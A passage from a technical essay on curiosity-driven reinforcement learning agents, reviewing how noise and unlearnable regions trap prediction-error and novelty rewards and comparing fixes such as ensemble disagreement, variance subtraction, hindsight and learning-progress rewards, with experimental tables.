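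They then removed the task reward and measured how much of the maze each agent covered. The curious agent scored 72, and an agent without curiosity scored 191. The curious agent's coverage had risen early in training and then declined. Taking away the weapon changed the scores little, to 87 and 217. Without the weapon, the curious agent tended to stay close to walls with varied textures, probably because its view changes most there when it moves. After losing one source of easy reward, it had moved to another, much as the thought experiments about banning the encryption device predict.

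Savinov and colleagues also placed a screen with random images in a corner of the agent's view. The table gives the average scores in a maze where each visit to the goal was worth 10 points. In the harder version, the agent never started in the same room as the goal.

| Task and screen | Without curiosity | With inverse-model curiosity |
|---|---|---|
| Easier maze, no screen | 27.0 | 23.8 |
| Easier maze, constant static | 11.6 | 7.7 |
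| Harder maze, no screen | 8.6 | 11.2 |
| Harder maze, constant static | 8.7 | 6.0 |
| Harder maze, agent switches among three pictures | 6.5 | 3.8 |

In the easier maze, static more than halved the score of the ordinary agent, which had no curiosity. That agent got no reward for watching the screen, so the static must have hurt it in some other way, most likely by making its view harder to learn from. A drop in a curious agent's score therefore does not prove that noise attracted it. The harder maze gives clearer evidence, because static barely changed the ordinary agent's score there, while the curious agent went from scoring above it to scoring below it. Savinov and colleagues propose a bonus for observations that take many steps to reach, and an agent with this bonus scored higher than both of the others in every version with a screen.

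A curious agent can also keep returning to danger. Burda and colleagues noticed that once their RND agent had collected all the game rewards it could reliably get, it kept interacting with things that could kill it. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, it jumped back and forth over a rolling skull, moved between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. They suggest that such moments are rare in the agent's experience because they are hard to reach, so the predictor still makes errors on them. The agent is responding to novelty rather than noise, after running out of easier novelty, and the bonus takes no account of the risk. In a game, dying means losing a life and restarting.

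### The dark room and the unreachable level

Rewarding an agent for correct predictions instead of wrong ones leads to the opposite failure. If an agent's reward is minus its prediction error, each toss of a fair coin lowers its reward by one bit, while a dark, silent room doesn't lower it at all once the agent has learned to expect darkness. Its best policy is to enter the room and do nothing. Orseau's agent that jumps into a trap has the same problem. Critics have also raised this problem against the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory that brains act to minimize surprise. Defenders usually reply that an animal expects to be fed and warm, so going hungry in the dark would surprise it. This reply depends on the animal's needs being built into its expectations, and a machine without such expectations would stay in the room.

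Static and darkness can both keep producing reward indefinitely because both rewards depend on the size of the prediction error, whereas the reward in Schmidhuber's theory depends on how the error changes.

Pathak's agent got stuck in a different way when it played *Super Mario Bros.* with only curiosity as a reward. After training on the first level, it covered an average distance of 319 on the third. After further training on the third level, that distance fell to 98. The agent could not get past a certain point, and it could already predict almost everything before that point. Its reward dropped to nearly zero and its policy slowly deteriorated, which Pathak and colleagues compare to boredom. On the first level, it got stuck about 38% of the way through, at a pit that takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to jump. There was plenty to learn beyond the pit, but the agent never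 saw any of it, so it got no reward for heading there.

### From test worlds to rich environments

None of these agents received a reward for compression progress. The experiments show what can go wrong with two substitutes, prediction error and novelty. They don't show whether a working measure of progress would do better, or how common such traps are beyond the particular agents tested.

Researchers built most of the televisions on purpose. The noise never ended, the agent could often reach it with one action, and the rest of the world was small. An agent that has learned to predict nine rooms has little left to be curious about except the noise. A richer world would give it more to learn, so noise should stay less tempting for longer. But a richer world also contains more noise, such as moving leaves, traffic and crowds, and an agent with more actions has more ways to produce noise itself.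 The experiments don't show which effect is larger. Compared with the televisions, the firing agent and the agent at the room boundary are better evidence that traps can arise unplanned, although both examples come from games.

Some agents that explore without a task reward do not get stuck on noise. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) describes an agent whose reward is based on learned relations between states that are close in time. It visited every cell of a 256-by-256 grid that contained a noisy region, so it got away from the noise, but coverage alone doesn't show how much time it lost there.

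The successes of curious agents, like their failures, are hard to generalize to richer worlds. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026) contrasts Atari, where curiosity can make a task reward unnecessary, with more complex Game Boy games, which an agent cannot complete through curiosity alone. It instead uses curiosity to search for interesting moments of play. It rewards an agent for screens that differ from those the agent has already seen, runs many versions with different settings, and selects the trajectories with the highest reward. Some of these trajectories use game mechanics that the main agent did not know about or could not use reliably.

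## Experiments with fixes that filter out noise

A designer who wants to keep surprise or novelty as the reward has to stop noise from counting as either. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, an early version of *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs*, start from a standard way of dividing up a model's average squared error:

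error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is the scatter of outcomes around their average. Bias is the gap between that average and the model's typical prediction, and it persists if the model is too simple. Variance is how much the prediction depends on the particular training examples, and it shrinks as they accumulate. An exploring agent should look for high variance, but it observes only the total error.

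Suppose a screen shows a brightness of 0 or 10 with equal probability. The best prediction is 5, and its squared error is always 25, all of it noise. If a model predicts the average of the n examples it has seen, the variance of that average adds 25/n to the error. The expected error is therefore 30 after five examples and 25.025 after 1,000. An agent rewarded for prediction error keeps receiving a reward of about 25 per look, even when further learning could remove only 0.025 of the error.

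### Disagreement among several models

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, estimate the variance directly. They train five world models, each with different initial weights and its own random sample of the agent's experience. The reward is the spread of their predictions:

r = (1/5) Σᵢ ‖fᵢ(x, a) − f̄(x, a)‖²

Here fᵢ(x, a) is what model i predicts after action a in situation x, and f̄ is the average of the five predictions. In an unfamiliar place the predictions differ, so the reward is high. They also differ at the screen at first, because each model was trained on a different handful of outcomes. But a prediction g has an expected squared error of (g − 5)² + 25, so training pushes every model toward 5. If the models average their examples, their predictions converge and the reward falls to about 2 after 10 examples and about 0.02 after 1,000,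 even though every prediction is still wrong.

Pathak and colleagues tested the disagreement reward with handwritten digits. A 0 always led to another 0, while a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. The disagreement reward fell almost to zero in both cases, whereas the prediction-error reward stayed higher for the random digits. In a copy of Burda's maze, the disagreement agent did about as well as a prediction-error agent when there was no television, and better when there was one.

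They also trained a real robot arm with the disagreement reward. On objects it had never handled, about 67% of its actions touched something, compared with 17% for random movements and 1% for a prediction-error agent. This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of filtering noise, because the disagreement and prediction-error agents also learned in different ways. The disagreement reward does not depend on what happens next, so a program can calculate how a small change in the action would alter the reward and adjust the policy directly. The prediction-error agent had to learn by trial and error.

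*Variational Dynamic for Self-Supervised Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists 26.47 million parameters for a disagreement ensemble, compared with 2.65 million for a single world model. An ensemble also needs more data, because every model needs enough samples of the noise to learn its average, and the agent spends that time in front of the television. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2022) adds that large ensembles are hard to train and that their models often converge on the same outputs too early. The reward then disappears while there is still something to learn.

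Models can also agree because they share a weakness. Pathak and colleagues give the example of a robot arm playing with a bunch of keys, whose movements follow physical laws but are extremely hard to predict. An agent rewarded for prediction error might play with the keys forever. Five models that are all too simple should eventually agree on the same poor prediction, and an agent rewarded for their disagreement would then move on. It would ignore an encrypted stream for the same reason, which offers some protection against Yudkowsky's encryption device. But it would also ignore any regularity that a better model could have found.

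### Subtracting the expected noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues use one network with two outputs, a predicted image ŝ and an expected variance σ̂² for each pixel. Training minimizes

(s − ŝ)² / (2σ̂²) + (λ/2) log σ̂²

A large σ̂² reduces the first term but increases the second. With λ = 1, the best value of σ̂² is the average squared error, which is 25 for the screen. The reward is the part of the error that the network did not expect:

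r = average over pixels of [(s − ŝ)² − η·σ̂²]

With η = 1, the screen's average reward is 25 − 25 = 0 once the network has learned how noisy it is.

Noise on demand had kept a pixel-predicting agent from exploring a small grid world, but the same noise barely affected how many states the new agent visited there. Mavor-Parker and colleagues then gave agents in *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders* an action that replaced the game image with a random photograph. Their agent did better than agents using RND, inverse-model features or plain pixel errors. Without the photographs, the RND and inverse-model agents did better than theirs, probably because predicting pixels is a weak basis for curiosity.

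For these two games the researchers set η to 2 and allowed negative rewards. With that setting, a well-learned noisy screen would yield 25 − 50 = −25 per look, so the agent is penalized for looking at noise rather than just indifferent to it. That helps against a noisy television, but it could also drive the agent away from places where noise occurs together with something worth learning.

The method has to distinguish noise from ignorance, but both first appear as error. A network that hasn't yet learned a difficult rule can lower its training loss by raising its variance estimate, σ̂². Subtracting that estimate from the error then removes the agent's incentive to study the rule. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that the method isn't guaranteed to separate the two cleanly. They also warn that variance estimates become unreliable on unfamiliar data, where a curious agent most needs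 them.

### Counting steps instead of surprise

Savinov and colleagues dropped prediction altogether. Their agent treats a view as novel only if it lies more than a few steps away from everything in its memory. They train a network on pairs of images from the agent's own path, labeling a pair "near" if at most five steps separate the two and "far" if many more do. During an episode, the network compares the current view with up to 200 stored ones. The bonus is

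b = α(β − C)

C is close to 1 if the current view is near something in memory and close to 0 if it is far from everything there. C is the 90th percentile of the network's scores rather than the maximum, so that one mistaken match doesn't erase the bonus. With β = 0.5, new places earn a bonus and familiar ones incur a small penalty. The agent stores a view only if it earned a bonus. If it stored every view, the previous one would always be a single step away and nothing would count as new.

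Changing the channel takes one step, so it should earn no bonus. Savinov and colleagues tested this in their easier maze, with the same screen in a corner of the agent's view. The table gives the average scores. The last column is for an agent that had access to its true position and earned a bonus for every new part of the maze it visited.

| Screen | Network trained beforehand | Network retrained during exploration | Bonus based on true position |
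|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.2 | 41.6 | 56.7 |
| Constant static | 18.7 | 28.2 | 38.8 |
| Static that changes on demand | 14.8 | 18.9 | 39.3 |
| 3 pictures, changed on demand | 19.8 | 24.3 | 37.7 |
| 10 pictures, changed on demand | 15.3 | 26.6 | 37.1 |
| 30 pictures, changed on demand | 13.1 | 18.5 | 37.4 |

The agent whose bonus was based on its true position still lost about a third of its score, even though no screen can affect that bonus, presumably because the screen made it harder to steer. Its losses were about the same with 3 pictures as with 30. The agent with the network trained beforehand did steadily worse as the number of pictures grew. Some of this may have nothing to do with the bonus, since the score of an agent without curiosity also fell, from 11.5 to 8.5.

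A likely explanation for the rest is that each picture stays on the screen until the agent presses a button, so two views with the same picture probably occurred close together in time. With three pictures, views from distant moments match by chance a third of the time, but with thirty they match only once in thirty. The screen is therefore a more reliable clue when there are more pictures, and the network may rate a new picture as a distant place. Constant static gives no such clue, so the network can learn to ignore it.

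Later methods replaced the near-or-far judgment with a continuous distance. In 2025 Jiang and colleagues rewarded an agent for its distance in time from the closest state in its memory. According to *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, the distance from a remembered state m to the current state s is, after perfect training,

d = log [p(s | s) / p(s | m)]

where p(s | m) is the probability of finding the agent in s at some later time after m, with sooner times counting more. If a television fills the whole view and has N equally likely channels, the probability of any one picture shrinks in proportion to 1/N. For large N, every doubling of the number of channels therefore adds log 2 to the distance. An improbable picture counts as remote even though one press of a button can produce it. With three channels, the agent soon has all the pictures in memory and earns nothing more. With a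 million, almost every press brings a picture it has not stored.

Randomness can make this distance misleading even without a noisy TV. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* describes a tree with two branches that are identical except that the agent moves down one level at every step on the left and stays where it is 90% of the time on the right. The agent trained with the distance bonus chose the right-hand branch because its states took longer to reach, even though there was nothing more to discover there.

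Wang and colleagues (2024) reward the distance between successive states, multiplied by a factor that cannot fall below 1. The bonus for a random picture therefore disappears only if the learned distance between the views before and after is small. Hou and colleagues tested this method and three of the other methods in their simulated valley, with and without noise on demand. The table gives the share of positions and speeds that each agent visited.

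| Method | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Variance subtraction | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Jiang and colleagues' distance bonus | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| Wang and colleagues' distance bonus | 89.2% | 32.5% |

Noise reduced the coverage of all four, though none lost as large a share as the agent with inverse-model features. Variance subtraction had low coverage even without noise, perhaps because it subtracts errors the agent could have learned from. The designers of a rival method, Learning Progress Monitoring, ran each method five times, so small differences mean little. In the same team's tests on *Space Invaders*, Wang and colleagues' method did best in the normal game, but its score dropped to zero when the game showed a random photograph if the agent did nothing.

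### Explaining chance after the event

Jarrett and colleagues begin with a player who bets that a die will land on six and loses. The player could not have predicted the loss, but can work out afterwards that the die must have shown a number from one to five. That explains the loss, so another bet would teach the player nothing about the game. Someone who didn't know the rules would still be puzzled by the loss even after seeing the die.

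Their method works the same way. After each step, a network called the generator looks at the situation x, the action a and the outcome, and produces a summary z of the part due to chance. A second network, f, then reconstructs the outcome from x, a and z. The reward is

r = (1/λ)·‖outcome − f(x, a, z)‖² + average of log [p(z | x, a) / p(z)]

For the two-brightness screen, z only has to record "bright" or "dark". The reconstruction is then exact and the first term is zero.

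Without the second term, the generator could copy the whole outcome into z. Every reconstruction would then be perfect, and the agent would never be curious about anything. The second term prevents this by penalizing a z that reveals the situation or the action. The look of the next room depends on where the agent is and which way it walks, so a z that described the room would be penalized. The brightness of the screen depends on neither, so z can include it without penalty. This holds even if the agent has to press a button to see the noise, because the noise can be treated as generated at every step, whether or not the agent presses the button.

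Jarrett and colleagues proved that this reward falls to zero everywhere the agent goes if training is ideal and the networks can represent the true answer. In practice, a third network, the critic, must estimate the penalty by comparing each z with those from other situations. The estimate tends to be too low and cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of examples compared. If it is much too low, predictable information can leak into z, and the reward then falls too soon.

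The researchers added the method to BYOL-Explore, an agent that earns rewards for errors in predicting learned features of the next image. They tested the agent with and without the method in a maze with four moving blocks and a marker behind each. When the blocks moved at random, the original agent rarely got beyond the first two markers. When the agent could fill its view with random pixels by staying idle, the original version stayed idle indefinitely. The version with hindsight explored the maze in both cases. It also coped with pixels that appeared at random, though it took slightly longer to adapt. RND did well with the moving blocks but performed badly when the agent could trigger the noise itself.

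In *Montezuma's Revenge* with randomly repeated actions, the original agent made almost no progress on curiosity alone, while the hindsight version found most of the rooms. Without the repeated actions, the two did equally well, so the filter didn't visibly hurt performance there. Each of these results averages three runs. The hindsight version also did better in most of the ten difficult Atari games tested, with one run each.

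Comparisons in the game *Bank Heist* are also hard to interpret. The player drives through mazes and robs banks, which reappear in random places whenever the car leaves and returns. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that an inverse-model agent kept driving in and out while dropping dynamite, whose explosions were also unpredictable. This raised its score, because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, but the agent saw less of the maze. Variance subtraction made the agent explore more and score less. Jarrett and colleagues used the score as their measure of exploration and reported that hindsight raised it enormously. The agents differed in other ways, so both results may be right, but a high score in this game is poor evidence that an agent avoids the noisy-TV trap.

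### Matching moments with their futures

*Temporal Representations for Exploration* (March 2026) uses two networks, one to turn a state and action into a list of numbers φ(s, a) and one to turn a later state into a list ψ(s_later). Training brings the two lists together if the later state really followed and pushes them apart if it came from elsewhere. The reward is the average remaining distance:

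r = average over later states of ‖φ(s, a) − ψ(s_later)‖

The agent therefore seeks situations where it is hard to tell what will follow. Static should not attract it, because the lists need to contain only details that help match a moment with its future. If a screen draws fresh static at every step, the present frame does not help identify a later one, so training does not lead the networks to record the static.

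With perfect training, the reward becomes the average of log [p(s_later) / p(s_later | s, a)], which compares how common a later state is overall with how likely it is given the current state and action. Suppose the agent spends 1% of its time at a television with N channels. Each picture makes up 0.01/N of its experience and has probability 1/N while the agent is watching. The ratio is 0.01 for any N, so adding channels does not make the television more attractive, whereas it does under Jiang and colleagues' distance.

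A drawback of the same formula is that an agent can reach its maximum value, zero, by always staying in one place, because the agent's future is then exactly like its past. The paper reports that this did not happen in practice, and argues that the agent's random early movements make such behavior hard to reach. The actual reward also never fades to zero, unlike a reward for compression progress, and the paper counts this as an advantage.

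The agent covered the whole 256-by-256 grid, but the researchers ran no other method there, so the result doesn't show that the grid's region of random colors would have trapped an ordinary curious agent. The agent also couldn't trigger the noise with an action. A random picture that stayed until the agent changed it would be a harder test, because the picture would help the networks match a moment with its near future, and training would then favor recording it.

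### Assumptions and costs

The table compares the methods with a prediction-error agent that has a single world model.

| Method | What it assumes about noise | Extra models | Noise tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | With enough examples, all models settle on the same average | Four more world models | Random digits, television with remote control, repeated actions, random numbers on demand |
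| Variance subtraction | The network can predict the noise level and tell it from its own ignorance | A second output on the same network | Random digits, random values and photographs on demand, reappearing banks |
| Reachability memory | The network can recognize that a random change takes only a step | A network that compares views, and a memory | Constant static, static on demand, 3 to 30 pictures on demand |
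| Later distance bonuses | The learned distance between random outcomes stays small | A distance model and a memory for Jiang and colleagues, several models for Wang and colleagues | Random numbers and photographs on demand |
| Hindsight | The agent can infer the random part afterwards and separate it from the situation and action | A generator and a critic | Randomly moving blocks, random pixels, pixels on demand, reappearing banks, repeated actions |
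| Contrastive temporal representations | Noise does not help to match a moment with its future | Two networks that replace the world model | A region of random colors |

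## Experiments with fixes that reward learning progress

The filters start from surprise or novelty and try to remove the noise. Agents rewarded for improvement, as Schmidhuber proposed in 1991, are the closest practical tests of his theory. The agents below measure falls in prediction error rather than the bits saved in compressing their whole history, and measured error can fall even when an agent has learned nothing.

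### False progress on a single observation

Suppose a program predicts the tosses of a fair coin. It gives heads a probability of 0.5, and after each toss it moves this estimate a tenth of the way toward the outcome. If the first toss is heads, the estimate rises to 0.55. The error on that toss falls from 0.5 to 0.45, so a reward equal to the improvement is 0.05. If the next toss is tails, the estimate drops to 0.495 and the error on that toss falls by 0.055. The reward averages 0.05 per toss whatever the current estimate, because the program always moves toward the latest outcome. After 1,000 tosses, the total reward is about 50, but the program predicts the coin no better than it did at the start.

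The false progress disappears if the designer scores the change on other tosses. With an estimate of 0.55, the average error on a new toss is 0.5, the same as before. On a history of 50 heads and 50 tails, that estimate raises the code length from 100 bits to 100.7. Under Schmidhuber's full measure, the agent would therefore lose 0.7 bits of reward when the estimate moved to 0.55 and regain them when it returned to 0.5.

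Graves, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) met this problem in *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks*, where a program chooses which task a network should practice next. They point out that training on an example nearly always lowers the error on that example, even if errors elsewhere rise. One of their remedies is to measure the improvement on a second example from the same task. They also considered measuring improvement only on the final task the network is meant to master, which seems more accurate. But those measurements are noisy, and early in training the network can't yet improve on a hard task, so learning the basics would earn no reward. Choosing tasks by learning progress sometimes halved the training time. An exploring agent has a harder job, because it can't always return to the same situation for a second example.

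Another remedy changes the learner instead of the measure. In *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward*, Linke, Ady and colleagues (2019) compared 14 intrinsic rewards in a simple test where an agent decides at each step which of several unknown quantities to sample. The quantities could be easy to predict, drift over time or be too noisy to learn. Simple rewards for the amount of learning, such as the size of the change in an estimate, worked well if each learner reduced its own learning rate when it was making no progress. In the coin example, a program that cut its step size from a tenth to a thousandth would earn only 0.0005 per toss. If the step size stayed constant, the false progress would never end.

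### Progress within regions

*Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) criticized Schmidhuber's 1991 design for comparing errors just before and just after a single experience. This comparison can be distorted by chance, and it fails completely for a learner that memorizes each outcome immediately, because the error on that outcome always drops to zero.

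Comparing average errors over time causes a different mistake if the agent changes its activity between measurements. Suppose a robot's average error is 10 when it predicts the results of gripping an object and 1 when it watches a wall. If it stops gripping and turns to the wall, its error falls by 9 although it has learned nothing. A robot rewarded for such drops would keep switching between activities.

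Oudeyer and colleagues therefore track errors separately for different kinds of situation. The program starts with one region that contains every combination of sensor readings and actions. When a region has collected a set number of examples, the program divides it in two, choosing the cut that makes the outcomes within each part as similar as possible. Every region has its own predictor and its own list of errors. Its learning progress is

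progress = average error 15 visits ago − average error now

where each average covers about 25 visits. The robot usually picks the action whose region shows the most progress, and sometimes acts at random.

They tested this on a simulated robot that controlled the speeds of its two wheels and the pitch of a sound. It had to predict its distance from a toy. The toy moved at random for one range of pitches, stood still for another and jumped to the robot for a third. After about 250 steps of trying everything, the robot concentrated on the sounds that made the toy jump to it, because the distance was then always close to zero and easy to learn. Later it switched to the sounds that stopped the toy, when the distance depended on how the robot drove. It rarely made the sounds that made the toy move at random.

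The robot learned more from random actions at first, because the curious robot was still busy with the easy sounds. But the curious robot reached its final accuracy on the stationary toy about 2.6 times as fast as the random one, averaged over 100 runs. Oudeyer and colleagues also put a physical robot dog on a baby's play mat with toys to bite and hit, and it too moved from easy activities to harder ones.

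In the simulation, the pitch alone separated what the robot could learn from what it could not. This suits a program that splits its data on one variable at a time. The method would be harder to apply to raw images, because no single pixel separates a television from the rest of a room.

### Comparison with an older model

A designer can do without regions by keeping an old copy of the world model and comparing it with the new one on the same observation. If the two copies are too close in time, they hardly differ, and the agent may stop exploring anything hard to learn. If they are too far apart, the agent keeps receiving rewards for progress that has already ended. Storing every intermediate version of a large network also takes too much memory.

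Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020), in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, replaced the stored copies with one running average of the model's parameters θ:

θ_old ← γ·θ_old + (1 − γ)·θ_new

r = error of θ_old − error of θ_new

With γ set to 0.9995, the old model reflects roughly the last 2,000 updates. The program calculates the reward when an observation arrives, before training on it, which prevents the false progress seen in the coin example.

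Their agent stood in the middle of a simulated room and could only turn its head. Each quarter of the room contained one kind of behavior, and the agent could see only one quarter at a time. In the mixed room, one ball stayed still, one moved back and forth and one moved at random. The fourth quarter held "animate" behavior, such as one ball chasing another or a ball that hid when the agent looked at it. In the noisy room, three of the quarters contained random movement. The researchers tried eight versions of the animate behavior and then tested the world model on new cases, such as objects in new positions.

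The table shows each agent's final accuracy (the inverse of its error) divided by the final accuracy of an agent that turned its head at random.

| Reward | Mixed room | Noisy room | Versions in which noise held the agent's attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress since the averaged older model | 7.83 | 13.79 | 0 of 8 |
| Progress since the previous update | 2.2 | 2.46 | 0 of 8 |
| RND | 1.25 | 0.85 | 4 of 8 |
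| Disagreement among three models | 0.62 | 0.76 | 7 of 8 |
| Prediction error | 0.62 | 0.59 | 8 of 8 |

The agent with the averaged model looked at the animate behavior early on and lost interest once it could predict that behavior, much as Schmidhuber's theory predicts. The agent that compared successive updates also avoided the noise, but in seven of the eight versions it showed no clear preference because the two models it compared were too similar. Disagreement among three models failed here, although it had worked on random digits, because the models never converged on a common prediction for the random movement.

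The size of the advantage is uncertain. The standard errors of the two best scores are 3.57 and 5.29, and the error bars in the learning curves cover only the best five of ten runs. Kim and colleagues also gave every agent the exact positions of the objects in view and specified in the world model which balls influenced one another. An agent with a camera would have to infer both.

### Learning Progress Monitoring

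Hou and colleagues keep no older model at all. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), uses a world model f and an error model g. The world model predicts the next observation from the current observation o and the action a, and the program updates it at regular intervals. The program also keeps a short queue of recent situations and the errors the world model made in them. From this queue, the error model learns what error to expect from the previous version of the world model. The reward is

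r = g(o, a) − log MSE(o_next, f(o, a))

MSE is the mean squared error, here averaged over the numbers that make up the observation. The reward is positive if the current world model predicts the new observation better than the previous version would be expected to.

On the screen with a brightness of 0 or 10, the squared error stays at 25, so the error model learns to predict log 25 and the reward is zero. If the squared error on a learnable scene falls from 16 to 4 between two versions, the reward is log 16 − log 4, or about 1.39. Variance subtraction also predicts errors, but it rewards the agent when an error is larger than predicted, whereas LPM rewards the agent when an error is smaller than the previous version's.

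The logarithm brings the reward closer to compression progress. If the errors follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and the code is adjusted to their spread, halving the mean squared error saves half a bit for each number in the observation. LPM's reward thus approximates the bits saved on the newest observation, but it leaves out the older history and the size of the model. Because of the logarithm, halving a tiny error earns the same reward as halving a large one, so an agent could keep earning rewards for refinements that hardly matter.

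Hou and colleagues support the method with two theorems about an idealized reward. They assume independent Gaussian noise, and they take the probability that a model with parameters θ gives to data D to depend only on its mean squared error:

log p(D | θ) = −c·log MSE(θ) + constant

The idealized reward is the average of log MSE(θ) over the models considered before seeing the data D, minus log MSE(θ_D), where θ_D is the model that fits D best. One theorem states that this reward is at least the information gain divided by c, so a large information gain guarantees a large reward. It also states that the reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero, provided that models with different errors give the data different probabilities. Hou and colleagues call the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but they prove only a lower limit, and a large reward can come with a small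 information gain.

The other theorem is meant to show why the method needs an average over earlier models. If the program compared θ_D with a single earlier model, the reward could be negative even though the agent had gained information. The proof requires an earlier model that fits D better than θ_D does, which is impossible when θ_D is the best fit, as Hou and colleagues recommend in practice. The theorems also assume that θ_D has already been fitted to the data that determine its score, whereas the program scores the world model on an observation it has not yet trained on. The program's approach is safer, but the proofs do not cover it, so the case for LPM rests mainly on its experiments.

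In the test with handwritten digits, LPM's reward fell to zero for both the repeated and the random digits within about 150 training steps. Variance subtraction took about 400 steps to reach zero and favored the random digits for part of that time. Jiang and colleagues' distance bonus kept favoring the random digits.

The next test was a 3-D maze of three rooms with 2,176 positions to visit and no task reward. In one version, a wall in the middle room showed static. In another, the agent saw a random photograph whenever it chose to do nothing. Over ten runs, LPM visited 1,434 positions with the static and 1,340 with the photographs, the most of any method in both cases. Without noise, the distance bonus did slightly better than LPM, with 1,276 positions against about 1,269. Averaged over the three versions, LPM led the next-best method by 95 positions, or 7.6%. But LPM also visited about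 165 more positions with static than without noise. Static should not help an agent explore, so differences of this size, including LPM's lead, may be due to chance.

In the simulated valley, noise on demand reduced LPM's coverage only from 76.5% to 67.0%, while the other methods lost much of theirs. LPM covered the most ground with noise, but four of the other methods covered more without noise.

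Hou and colleagues also tested three Atari games, each with and without random photographs, and LPM scored highest in four of the six cases. With the photographs, LPM's score fell by 3.9% in *Space Invaders* and 4.7% in *Up'n Down*, and rose by 0.3% in *Ms. Pac-Man*. These results are averages over 128 runs, so they are better evidence than the maze results. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, LPM reached a meaningful score within 20 million steps, while RND needed at least 40 million.

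### Curiosity-Critic

LPM pays for progress that has just happened. *Curiosity-Critic* instead estimates how much progress is still possible. The derivation begins with a reward for improvement on the whole history. Let e_i(θ) be the error of model θ on observation i. When the program updates the model from θ_t to θ_(t+1), the reward is

r_t = sum over i ≤ t of [e_i(θ_t) − e_i(θ_(t+1))]

The program would have to recheck every past observation at every step. But if later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the intermediate errors cancel when the rewards are added up, and the total is

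total = sum over t of [e_t(θ_t) − e_t(θ_end)]

This is the total from Schmidhuber's theory, except that it uses errors instead of bits and leaves out the size of the model. The agent gets the same total if its reward at each visit is the current error minus the error that will remain at the end of training.

Nobody knows the remaining error in advance, so a second network, the critic, estimates it. After each update, the program measures the world model's new error on the same observation and trains the critic to predict that number. The reward for visiting state s and taking action a is

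r = current error − critic's estimate for (s, a)

Two older rewards are special cases. If the designer assumes that the remaining error is always zero, the reward is plain prediction error, as in Schmidhuber's 1990 system. If the designer uses the error right after the update, the reward is one-step improvement, which the paper attributes to Schmidhuber's 1991 work. Schmidhuber's 1991 system actually rewarded changes in a learned estimate of the error, so a poor result for one-step improvement isn't evidence against that design.

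The critic smooths out the randomness of one-step improvement but does not remove the false progress. In the coin example, the error is 0.5 before the update and 0.45 after. The critic would learn to predict 0.45, and the agent would still earn a reward of about 0.05 per toss.

The researchers tested the method on a 30 × 30 grid. Each of the 450 cells in the left half shows a fixed pattern of 200 black or white pixels, while each cell in the right half shows a new random pattern at every visit. The score is the average distance between the world model's predictions and the true patterns in the left half after 35,000 steps, so lower is better. A model that predicted 0.5 for every pixel would score about 7.07. The table gives averages over five runs.

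| Reward | Final error on the learnable cells | Late steps spent in the learnable half |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.114 | about 0% |
| Visit counts | 5.588 | 58.7% |
| One-step improvement | 2.939 | 32.2% |
| None (random movement) | 2.348 | 42.6% |
| RND, given the agent's position | 2.220 | 52.8% |
| Critic as a table with one entry per cell | 1.912 | 32.0% |
| Critic as a neural network | 1.858 | 70.9% |
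| True noise level in place of the critic | 1.736 | 95.3% |

The prediction-error agent learned nothing useful. One-step improvement did far better but still did worse than random movement, which suggests that a crude measure of progress can be worse than none. The neural critic's error was 21% lower than that of random movement, and it fell below 3.0 after 13,400 steps, compared with 34,400 for one-step improvement. By step 400, the critic's estimate for the random cells was within 5% of the true noise level, long before the world model had learned the patterns, because predicting the size of an error is easier than predicting 200 pixels.

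Time in the learnable half does not explain all of these scores. The agent rewarded for low visit counts spent more time there than the random agent but learned much less, while the agent whose critic had one entry per cell spent less time there and learned more. The order of visits may also matter, because training on random patterns can disturb what the network has learned about other cells.

The program also replaced every negative reward with zero. On a random cell, chance makes the reward positive on some visits and negative on others. A reward that is +0.3 or −0.3 with equal probability averages zero, but it averages 0.15 when the negative values are replaced with zero. Schmidhuber's measure deducts losses, so the tested versions lack one of its protections against noise.

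### Large worlds and slow discoveries

The experiments support part of Schmidhuber's engineering claim. Agents rewarded for well-measured progress were less distracted by noise than agents rewarded for error, and they usually built better world models or explored more. But the advantage depended heavily on how the agent measured progress, and it shrank or disappeared in some tests without noise. Each team tested its own method, and none of the three recent teams compared its method with the other two.

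The evidence is also limited to small or simplified worlds. *Curiosity-Critic* reports results only for the grid, where nothing blocks the agent's way and a random walk soon reaches the learnable half. In a maze with long corridors, random movement would be a weaker baseline, but the agent would have to travel a long way before its reward showed there was anything to learn. LPM worked on images from mazes and Atari games, but these are far simpler than a street or a laboratory.

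Learning progress is particularly hard to detect on patterns that take a long time to learn. Suppose an agent needs 100,000 observations to halve its squared error on some pattern, and it updates its world model every 100 observations. Each of the 1,000 updates then lowers the logarithm of the error by about 0.0007 on average. Chance differences between one observation and the next could easily be a hundred times larger, so the agent would have trouble telling this pattern from noise. Comparing the current model with an older one, as Kim and colleagues do, makes slow progress easier to see, but the agent then takes longer to notice when progress has stopped.

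Progress can also pause before a breakthrough. If an agent studies a code for 10,000 steps without improving and would crack it on the next attempt, LPM gives it no reward during those 10,000 steps. Curiosity-Critic aims to estimate future progress but has the same problem, because its critic learns from the world model's current errors. While the error stays at 7, the critic learns to predict about 7, and the code looks as unlearnable as static. Giving up may be the right decision on average, since Herrmann and Schmidhuber's theorems imply that long stagnation makes further progress unlikely, but an agent that always gives up will miss the breakthroughs that do follow long stagnation.

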